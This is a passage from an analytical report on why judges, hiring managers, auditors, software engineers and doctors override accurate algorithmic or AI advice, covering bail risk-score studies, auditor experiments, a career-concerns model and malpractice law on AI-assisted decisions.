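The low number could mean that few Canadian doctors used diagnostic AI in those years, or that those who did saw no need for legal advice. It does suggest that doctors' practical legal questions about AI go well beyond the fear of a wrong diagnosis. In a survey, a doctor who avoids a note-taking tool because of privacy law may tick the same "liability" box as a radiologist who overrules correct alarms, although only the radiologist is under-relying on advice.

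Doctors can also use a tool often without relying on it, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did. To learn whether fear of liability changes reliance, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors that the hospital would cover any claim arising from an AI-assisted decision. They could then compare how often each half overrides the tool's alarms and all-clears, and how often those overrides are right.

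## Judges and hiring managers who overrule scores

American judges already have more protection than that experiment would offer doctors. Nobody can sue a judge for damages over an ordinary ruling, even if she releases someone who then attacks a stranger. Hiring managers also face little legal risk when a new employee quits after a month. Yet both groups often overrule their scores, which suggests that liability isn't the main reason people override accurate tools, although many judges still have to worry about voters and the press.

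Opacity is also a weak explanation for why judges overrule scores, because they can usually see which facts went into a score. They may overrule it because they know something it leaves out, because they care about something other than the outcome it predicts, or because they are wrong.

### Bail decisions and risk scores

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. She can release him without conditions, require check-ins or treatment, demand a deposit (cash bail), or keep him in jail. No court has convicted him yet, so she isn't supposed to punish him. She mainly has to predict whether he will miss a court date or commit another crime.

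Risk scores use a defendant's records to predict whether they will miss court or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a common one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It combines nine factors, mainly earlier convictions, missed court dates and age, and leaves out race and gender. The judge sees one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes/no warning about violence. A separate set of rules turns these into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

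Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated how much a more sophisticated algorithm could improve on judges' decisions. In their simulations, courts could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. The judges in the data had not seen this algorithm's predictions, so the results show how much they might have gained from it but don't show whether they would have followed it.

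### Outcomes nobody can observe

Such estimates have a selection problem because researchers can see whether a released defendant got into trouble, but not whether a jailed one would have if released.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 120 of them (15%) miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also release 800, but 100 of those are people the judge kept in jail. Of the 700 whom both would release, 91 missed court or committed a crime. The algorithm's rate would be 12.6%, better than the judge's, if 10 of the other 100 did the same, but 16.4%, worse than the judge's, if 40 did. Nobody can check which is true, because the judge kept those 100 in jail. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that researchers want to improve.

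Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by studying a court that assigns cases to judges almost at random. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and some release almost everyone below a given risk score. Misconduct among the people they release is therefore close to what it would be if everyone below that score went free. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against release rate, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of scores.

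They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides recommendations only because she prefers to release more people will match the algorithm exactly, so any difference must come from which people she chooses to release.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

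The data covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s. Its judges had training in how the scores worked and could see every factor behind them. The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

These override rates are a little misleading, because Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as detained if they did not get out. If a judge set a modest bail, expecting the defendant to pay it, and the defendant couldn't find the money, the judge would appear to have overridden a recommendation to release.

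About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at their own release rate. On average, their choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better. The 90% figure has a standard error of six points and barely changed with other methods.

They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would get into trouble if everyone were released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble, so judges would have been jailing the safer people. But if the true average for all defendants were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%,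 the figure for jailed defendants would be about 21%, and judges would have been jailing the riskier people.

### What the better judges seem to know

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. They used a generous threshold, counting a judge as stronger unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm. Compared with the algorithm, the stronger group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points and the weaker group raised it by 3.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, politics and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

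To find out whether the judges had useful private information, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so they were probably responding to something relevant when they departed from their usual pattern. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so their departures seem to have added noise.

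The pretrial report contained several facts that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. The two groups also attached different conditions to release. The table shows how much more or less often the stronger judges used each condition at the same risk score.

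| Condition | Stronger judges compared with weaker ones |
|---|---|
| Cash bail | −9.9 points |
| Supervision before trial | +12.8 points |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | +9.3 points |
| No contact with the victim | +7.2 points |

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey. The stronger ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race, so they may have been better at judging who could afford bail. But treatment or supervision might also prevent some misconduct, in which case part of these judges' advantage came from reducing risk rather than predicting it.

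The best evidence of error is that unrelated cases influenced some judges' decisions. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rates hardly changed. The extra detentions fell mainly on people the algorithm rated as low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not clearly fall. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

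These judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A judge who spends more time with defendants might learn more of what the score leaves out. For example, Kentucky's score treated people without a permanent address as high-risk, but a charity worker told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients came back to court with her organisation's help.

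### Overrides that serve another goal

An override that looks like a mistake may be deliberate if the judge cares about something other than the risk the score predicts. By law, the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could consider only missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges were pursuing other goals anyway. They found similar results when they counted only violent crime, which the judges who did badly overall might have been focusing on, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society.

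Fairness did not explain the weaker judges' results either. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble. In every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge might still show mercy for an unrecorded reason, such as a sick child at home, and so break the bail rules without misjudging the risk.

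Judges may legitimately consider more than risk at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that when judges began to receive risk scores for sentencing, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. There was no detectable gain in public safety, and imprisonment did not fall. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested other aims, particularly by being lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, but being young raises a score that predicts only reoffending. If the risk of reoffending were all that mattered, the judges relied on the scores too little, but they may have been right given their other aims.

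In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac add that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what happened with the blood-clot tool. Judges elsewhere hardly used a similar tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews about a sentencing score meant to help judges and other court officials find people who could safely avoid prison. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some did not know their courtroom was supposed to have it.

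### What changed when courts introduced scores

Kentucky tried to make judges release more people by requiring them to consider a risk score. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the score, the share would have risen by 37 points, so the actual increase was about a ninth of what the state might have expected.

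Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a much larger effect in marginal cases in the same state. Kentucky's judges saw an explicit recommendation in some cases and only the risk prediction in others, so Albright could separate the effects of the two. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%, even though they told judges nothing new about the defendant's risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' "liability" for mistakes. Judges can't be sued for these decisions, so "liability" must mean blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. In the cost model used earlier, this lowers the penalty for following the algorithm when it is wrong.

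Randomised trials give less reason to expect large benefits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a 30-month trial between 2017 and 2019 gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases but not others, depending on the case number, which a court employee assigned in order of arrival. A 2020 analysis found little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the PSA's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

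The study of the 62 judges made a different comparison, so its result does not necessarily contradict this one. The Dane County researchers tested the tool's recommendations unchanged, while Angelova and colleagues first adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. A tool that recommends cash bail for too many people can do badly in the Dane County test even if it ranks defendants by risk better than a judge does. Dane County's judges also decided at a hearing, where they may have learned information that was not in the file. This evidence does not clearly show that they relied too little on the score when they ignored it.

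A similar trial in Utah could show more about what judges know. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges there made the first decision from files alone. The researchers obtained the same files, so they can check whether a judge who overrode the PSA had seen something useful, such as a detail in the police officer's statement.

### Voters and the press

Some of a judge's mistakes are more visible than others. If she releases someone who then commits a murder, her name may be in the newspaper. If she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody will know. A judge who wanted only to protect herself would therefore follow recommendations to detain and be quick to override recommendations to release.

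*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure increased reliance on the algorithm without noticeably improving decisions. At other times, self-protection cannot fully explain how judges decide, since those in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining.

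Some judges also seem to use scores to justify decisions they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in the pretrial hearings it studied, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited scores selectively to justify harsh conditions. The Intercept reports a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It quotes Megan Stevenson, the economist who worked with Doleac, saying that judges read "moderate risk" as low for white defendants and high for Black ones. Judges' better knowledge of individual defendants would not easily explain that difference.

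### Accurate for the wrong target

All of this assumes the score predicts the right thing. Most scores are based on arrests and convictions, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. A critic quoted by Government Technology says police arrest African Americans six times as often as white Americans for similar crimes, and that this disparity in the data must affect the algorithm.

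Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of defendants in each of two groups would commit a crime if released. Police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. A score that predicts new arrests with perfect accuracy puts the risks at 10% and 5%, and a court that detains everyone above 8% jails only the first group. A judge who noticed this and released more people from the first group would be correcting an injustice, but a study that counts new arrests would record her overrides as errors.

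This objection applies to the study of the 62 judges, including its test of racial fairness, because the study measures new crime by arrests. However, the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. Judges also see the same criminal records as the algorithm, and in this study the weaker judges gave more weight to race. Mullainathan, who worked with Kleinberg, points out that judges' decisions are inconsistent, often mistaken and unequal in their effects. Biased records are therefore a good reason to distrust a score's reported accuracy, but they don't show that a judge's override is better.

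### Managers who hired against a test

Employers face a similar problem when they use tests to choose between applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work at different times across 131 locations. Managers saw the results but could still hire whom they liked. The researchers measured how long workers stayed, which matters to such firms because they have to hire and train a replacement for everyone who leaves. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

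Among managers who had applicants with similar test scores to choose from, those who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. Managers might overrule the test because of something they learned in an interview, but if that information had been useful, the managers who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

A manager might accept a shorter stay in return for a more productive worker. Hoffman and colleagues examined output per hour, which some of the firms recorded, and concluded that this trade was unlikely to explain the result. They had no measure of some qualities a manager might want, such as getting on with the team or being kind to customers. The firms also did not assign managers at random. A manager at an unpleasant workplace might lose staff quickly and also make more exceptions because she is desperate to fill vacancies. Still, the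 researchers think bias or error explains many of the exceptions, and suggest that firms could hire better by limiting managers' discretion.

A strict limit would also stop the people who make good exceptions. One in ten of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, and an employer may have managers like them. The employer could try to let only those managers overrule the test, but identifying them would take a great many decisions. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to judge reliably how well each one did.

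## Auditors and software engineers who answer for the result

Most professionals have to justify their work to someone long before any court is involved. An audit partner reviews the auditor's file, an inspector may read it later, and a software engineer's colleagues can usually tell whose change broke the system. Psychologists have studied this kind of accountability for decades. Its effect depends on what people have to justify and to whom.

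In their 1999 review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People weigh evidence more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person whose views they don't know. Judging people only on the outcome works less well and tends to make them defend earlier choices, for example by putting more money into a failing project. People who know their audience's view often just adopt it.

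An auditor who has to explain her reasoning has reason to examine a tool's output closely, but if the tool is opaque, she will find little to put in the explanation. If she knows that her superiors like or dislike the tool, she may follow their opinion regardless of how accurate the tool is. The judges who became more likely to follow detention recommendations just before an election may have been responding to an audience in the same way.

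### A bank's loan losses

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair. Some figures in those accounts are estimates, such as the amount a bank sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover. If that amount is too low, the bank's profit looks too high. Audit firms often ask their own valuation specialists for a second estimate, and some are building AI systems to provide one.

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors treat the same evidence differently when it comes from an AI. A 2019 version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with four years' experience on average. They read about an invented bank. Their own firm's evidence indicated that the bank's earnings might be overstated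 by $28 million, but its managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change the figure.

Some participants read that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others read that it came from the firm's AI system, Amadeus. The evidence and the statements about its accuracy were identical. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. The bank had either applied detailed market data uniformly or let its loan officers and analysts use their judgement. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figure. The table shows the average adjustments in millions of dollars.

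| Bank's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, based on market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Varied, based on staff judgement | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors who heard from the AI proposed an adjustment 43% smaller than auditors who heard from human specialists did. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgement, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Auditors thought more highly of the bank's evidence when its method was systematic, whether the AI or the specialists had contradicted it, but this reduced their adjustments more when the AI had contradicted it. In the 2022 paper, auditors also made smaller adjustments after evidence from the AI, particularly when management's inputs were relatively objective.

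The evidence about the bank's method is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 participants for failing a question about which version they had read. When they included all 199, they could no longer show that the bank's method changed how auditors treated the AI (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, so some of the discount may fade as auditors get used to AI.

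The case has no correct adjustment, so nobody can measure how far off each auditor was. But the firm described both sources as equally accurate, so accuracy gave the auditors no reason to treat them differently. Opacity is also an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the methods and reports were the same. Liability should have pushed the auditors the other way. According to the 2019 paper, they have strong legal and regulatory reasons not to dismiss evidence against a client's estimate, since managers may bias such estimates in their own favour.

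The auditors knew the client's views, and an auditor who proposes an adjustment has to argue for it. Participants thought managers would be harder to convince with evidence from the AI than from human specialists. The difference in adjustments remained after the researchers controlled for this belief, so the belief probably isn't the whole explanation. The experiment did not vary whom the auditors answered to, so it could not measure the effect of accountability directly.

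### Self-protection and ownership

Later experiments suggest that some auditors discount AI because it threatens their view of themselves. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on advice from specialists who had relied on AI. In the first, auditors who had just thought about their weakest skills discounted the advice and considered the specialist less competent, while those who had thought about their strongest skills did not. The specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same for everyone. In the second, auditors who had thought about their strengths gave the advice more weight than a neutral group did. The researchers write in the Illinois CPA Society's *Digital Exclusives 2026* (2026) that what looks like algorithm aversion may be self-protection.

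These experiments are good evidence that something besides liability and opacity affects reliance, because thinking about one's strengths doesn't change the law or make an AI easier to understand. They don't show how large the effect is in a real audit, where an auditor may have other worries and nobody asks her to list her strengths first.

Auditors also seem less likely to follow up warnings from data analysis if they played no part in developing it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can modify it. A large firm can't let every auditor help design its software, but the audit study also found a cheap intervention that improved auditors' use of tests they had not helped develop.

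Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. If so, asking auditors to justify their reasoning should make them discount AI evidence less, as long as the person asking hasn't already shown which answer they prefer. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that how a firm describes an AI's ability to adapt also influences how much people rely on it.

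The discount probably also varies with the decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, call the effect "highly contextually dependent". They distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, from decisions about what to report to outsiders such as regulators and investors. A manager may want a defence for a figure she reports to them that she wouldn't need for an internal decision.

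### Putting the AI in the audit file

Regulators have criticised auditors for relying too little on human specialists, but have also worried that auditors will rely too much on technology. In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on documenting the use of AI in audits. How such records affect reliance depends on what auditors have to explain. Ignoring an AI is easier if they have to explain only why they followed it, while they have a reason to agree with it if they have to explain only why they rejected it. Requiring them to explain their decision either way would come closest to the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves judgement.

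Many auditors remain uneasy about AI. In a poll reported in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, 48% said that using AI risks eroding public trust in the profession, 44% said it does not, and most were not comfortable using AI to support decisions. Firms still seem to benefit from investing in it. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process* estimates firms' investment from the number of AI workers in a large set of employee résumés, and reports gains in audit quality and efficiency. Those gains don't show that individual auditors rely on AI as much as they should, since a firm can benefit from a tool even if its staff discount much of the output.

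### Engineers who could not vouch for their code

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) found that checking AI output was a burden for software engineers, even though they can run a program and read its code, which might make checking easier for them than for auditors. The researchers interviewed 21 people at SoftHouse, a pseudonym for a Danish company with 1,200 employees. Its customers include health services and tax authorities, for whom a software fault can have legal or safety consequences.

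SoftHouse began promoting AI in January 2025. It dropped its first coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, after three months because of complaints about quality, and switched to Anthropic's Claude tools. Staff did not have to use them, but the company defined five levels of AI use and wanted people to reach the upper ones.

One engineer had to make notifications work on both Android and Apple phones and had no idea how. He stopped feeling stressed about the task because he knew Claude would analyse the problem and propose solutions, but then he wondered whether he could stand behind the result. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. Another worried about "not being able to fully vouch for the result". A third read the AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and a fourth said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible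 for the code.

Accountability made these engineers check the AI's work, as it seems to have done in Urbanside's chest department. But a chest radiologist already knows what a nodule looks like when a tool points to one. The engineer with the notifications was asking for code he couldn't have written himself, so the code was harder for him to judge.

The company had rules on some matters, such as which data staff could give to an AI, but it was still writing a general policy. Its culture was to trust employees as gatekeepers for quality. Alami and colleagues argue that trust without clear rules left employees to work out for themselves what was compliant. One manager had heard colleagues say, "I don't know what I'm allowed to do, so I don't do anything." This is low use rather than under-reliance, because these people had never asked the AI for an answer.

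Clearer rules could help them, but would do less for the engineer with the notifications. He knew he was responsible for the code but didn't know whether it worked. Alami and colleagues note that people can feel anxious even when responsibility is clear, if they can't understand or test what they have to answer for. Clarifying who is responsible may therefore leave much of the reluctance in place unless engineers also get time to check the code and help from someone who understands it.

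### What one company can show

All ten software engineers in the study expressed anxiety about accountability, compared with three of the other 11 participants. These figures are weak evidence of how common the worry is. The interviewers asked people how they felt about being responsible for code they had not written, which invites such an answer, and counted anyone who expressed the worry even once. Participants also volunteered through the director of the company's AI programme. Nineteen of the 21 had worked in software for at least ten years, so younger engineers may feel differently.

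Alami and colleagues did not measure how often engineers rejected correct code, so their study can't show under-reliance. SoftHouse missed its target of getting half its engineers to adopt AI within a year. The researchers attribute the limited adoption mainly to customers' restrictions, a lack of suitable uses in some jobs and the demands of ordinary work. They found little opposition to AI itself.

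The study covers only one firm, but it suggests a plausible way for the problem to arise. An engineer who remains responsible for AI work she doesn't fully understand spends time checking it or gives the AI less to do. The company's strict quality standards may have made the problem worse than it would be elsewhere, and engineers may have found it easier to limit what the AI did because using it was optional. A company could test whether clear rules matter by giving them to a random half of its teams, then comparing how often each half used the AI and how many faults reached customers.

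### Fear of looking less skilled than the AI

An employee may also ignore good advice because following it could damage her career. If a doctor drops her own diagnosis in favour of the AI's, her manager may conclude that the AI is better at her job. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this worry in *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors*. Their model is about doctors, but the paper notes that accountants and lawyers also face tools that could help or replace them.

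In the model, a patient has two medical tests. One matters because it is abnormal exactly when the patient has the disease. The other may be abnormal for unrelated reasons. The doctor and the AI can each miss an abnormality or misidentify which test matters, but neither mistakes a normal result for an abnormal one. Each diagnoses the disease after finding an abnormality on the test they treat as the one that matters.

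The doctor and the AI can therefore disagree because the AI detected something the doctor missed, or because they weighed the same finding differently. Li and colleagues call these attention differences and comprehension differences. The doctor can tell them apart if the AI shows which abnormalities it detected and which test it gave weight to. An opaque AI gives only its diagnosis, so she has to work out how likely each explanation is.

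The career model then adds four assumptions:

- Skilled doctors always know which test matters, while less skilled ones judge this worse than the AI does.
- Each doctor knows how skilled she is, but her manager doesn't.
- The manager sees what the doctor saw, her first and final diagnoses, and whatever the AI showed her.
- Doctors care only about appearing skilled.

If the AI explains its reasoning, a skilled doctor can see when it has picked the wrong test, and she keeps her diagnosis. A less skilled doctor should defer to the AI in the same situation, but deferring would reveal that she is less skilled, so she keeps her diagnosis too. If the AI is opaque, even a skilled doctor has to consider that she may have overlooked something, so she changes her diagnosis. Her less skilled colleague can then do the same "without losing face".

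In a hypothetical group of 400 patients, a skilled doctor sees an abnormality only on the unimportant test, but she has overlooked one on the important test in 100 of them. The AI never overlooks an abnormality but picks the wrong test 10% of the time, so it diagnoses the disease in all 100 sick patients and in 30 of the 300 healthy ones. The doctor would not have made any of these 130 diagnoses, yet 77% of them are correct. If the AI is opaque, she does best to follow it every time. If it explained itself, she would accept the 100 correct diagnoses and reject the 30 wrong ones.

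Opacity therefore makes skilled doctors perform worse, and its benefit comes from less skilled doctors. Suppose a less skilled doctor picks the right test 85% of the time, 40% of patients have the disease, and the unimportant test is abnormal in 20% of patients. When the only abnormality is on a test that he considers unimportant but the AI treats as decisive, the AI is right about 81% of the time. If the AI explained its diagnosis, he would reject it in all these cases to protect his reputation.

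The model's main result is that an opaque AI can lead to more accurate diagnoses than one that explains its advice, provided that a large enough share of doctors are less skilled and that doctors overlook enough abnormalities to give even the skilled ones reason to doubt themselves. This contradicts the usual view that opacity only reduces reliance. But the manager in the model never finds out which patients had the disease. A real manager sometimes does, and may then think less of a doctor who stubbornly rejected correct advice than of one who accepted it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme to assume doctors care only about reputation, although they say the result holds for doctors who also care about accuracy if their career worries are strong enough.

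The model also allows a remedy other than opacity, which is to keep the manager from seeing which doctors changed their minds. Less skilled doctors would then have no reason to imitate skilled ones, and explanations could help both groups.

Li and colleagues think their distinction helps explain why radiologists at Urbanside relied on AI for lung nodules but not for breast cancer. Finding a nodule mostly means noticing it, whereas an abnormal area in a breast is harder to interpret. Their explanation fits the observations, but so do the explanations based on time and image quality, and nobody measured whether the breast radiologists feared for their reputations.

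### Separating career worries from fear of lawsuits

Both motives can make a doctor reject correct advice, so counting her overrides doesn't show how much each motive contributes. The experiment suggested earlier, in which a hospital promises to cover any claims against a random half of its doctors over AI-assisted decisions, would test only the fear of lawsuits. The hospital could add a second random split within each group, so that managers see every change from the first diagnosis to the final one for half the doctors and only the final diagnosis for the rest.

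If career worries affect doctors' decisions, doctors should follow the AI more when managers can't see that they changed their minds, even with the same legal protection. The promise to cover claims should change their decisions if they fear lawsuits, even when managers see everything, though they might follow the AI less after an alarm and more after an all-clear. The hospital would have to keep the full record for every doctor, because deleting it could also remove evidence from a lawsuit. It would also have to make clear that managers would not use claims in promotion decisions, because otherwise a lawsuit could still harm a doctor's career after the hospital had paid the claim.

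The same experiment could expose a conflict between the two kinds of protection. If the hospital records a radiologist's first reading to help her defend herself to jurors, her manager can also see every time she deferred to the AI.

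## Rules and proposals on who pays for AI errors

Changing liability law would not end professionals' career worries, but courts and lawmakers can change who pays when an AI's advice harms someone. The law is already clear that nobody can sue the AI itself, because it is not a legal person, and that a doctor who uses AI is still liable for her own carelessness. It is much less clear what a careful doctor would do when an opaque tool contradicts her, or how courts should divide damages between her, the hospital and the tool's maker.

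### Standard care as the safe choice

Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care. Their argument rests on the test for negligence, in which the AI's accuracy is not a factor. If a doctor gives an unusual treatment because an AI recommended it, and the treatment does harm, she is liable. If she rejects an unusual recommendation that would have been better, she is not liable, because she has given standard care. When the AI recommends standard care, she is not liable for following it, but she is liable if she rejects it and the patient is harmed as a result.

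The cost model shows how this would affect her decisions. Suppose the harm from a wrong decision is 1 and liability costs her 4.

| The AI recommends | She follows it and it is wrong | She overrides it and it was right | She follows if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Not liable (F = 0) | Liable (O = 4) | 17% |
| Something unusual | Liable (F = 4) | Not liable (O = 0) | 83% |

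The doctor in the opening example follows the AI when it recommends standard care and overrides it otherwise, so her patients never benefit from its unusual advice, even though it is right in 69% of disagreements. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* that if following AI becomes standard care, doctors who ignore it might be the ones held to account.

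This argument is about legal doctrine and may not describe what juries do. The mock jurors described earlier were no harsher on doctors who accepted unusual advice than on those who rejected it. Still, a doctor's lawyer will probably advise her based on the doctrine.

### Can a doctor be negligent for not using a better AI?

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) concludes that doctors currently have no general duty under English law to use or follow an AI tool, even if it is more accurate than most doctors. The paper examines the argument, which a patient might make, that a reasonable doctor would have used such a tool.

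English courts apply two tests to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. Many responsible doctors work without AI, so *Bolam* protects a doctor who does the same. Under *Bolitho*, a patient can still argue that the whole profession's practice is outdated, and judges have already used this test to examine why doctors did not use available diagnostic technology.

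Berz gives several reasons why a better average score should not settle the matter. The tool's test data may not resemble this patient. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor. It may also improve results overall while doing worse for ethnic minorities or people with rare conditions, who would then bear the cost of everyone else's gain. In the article's account, a duty to use a tool arises only when three conditions hold:

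- Regulators have approved it.
- A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England's health service, has endorsed it.
- Doctors have enough information about its purpose, training data and limits to judge when it applies.

A doctor who then doesn't use the tool would have to explain why. She could say that the patient fell outside the group the tool was designed for, or had refused its use, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

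A duty to follow a particular output would also require that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it. Berz suggests heat maps and lists of the most influential features for this purpose, but acknowledges that these can overwhelm doctors. A stronger objection is that heat maps did little to help clinicians recognise wrong output in the experiments described earlier. A tool could therefore satisfy the legal condition without making the doctor any better at deciding when to follow it. Evidence of how often the tool is right when doctors disagree with it would probably be a better condition.

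A patient also has to prove that using the tool would have made a difference. In the opening example, the professional is wrong in 200 cases and the AI is right in 180 of them, so it would probably have given the correct answer. But if she follows correct advice only 30% of the time, she would have changed her mind in 54 of the 200. The professional could argue that the tool would have made no difference because she would have ignored it.

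Judges faced a similar argument in *Bolitho*. A doctor who had failed to come to a sick child said she would not have put a breathing tube in even if she had come. The judges asked whether leaving the tube out would itself have been negligent, and decided it would not. A duty to use AI may therefore achieve little in court unless ignoring its output can also be negligent.

### Wrong advice and missing records

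A doctor who makes a mistake by relying on an endorsed AI tool is in a fairly good legal position. Berz gives the example of a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI tool found no brain tumour, when the patient does have one. Relying on the tool would normally count as reasonable, unless the doctor ignored its stated limits or other evidence that something was wrong. If a mistake could be fatal, the doctor may be obliged to investigate further simply because there is no discernible reason for the tool's output.

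Poor records could weaken a defence. In *Keefe*, an English court was sceptical of an employer's case because the employer had never made the noise measurements the law required. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a court declined to hold a missing call log against the defendant, partly because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that judges could apply the same reasoning to AI. If a hospital should have saved a tool's output and the doctor's response but did not, the court may draw conclusions in the patient's favour, which would make opacity a legal risk for whoever uses the tool.

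The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Because the logs would also show every time a doctor overrode a correct warning, they could raise the penalty for wrongly overriding a tool as well as for wrongly following it.

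### The Alabama case

Companies can protect themselves through their contracts. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

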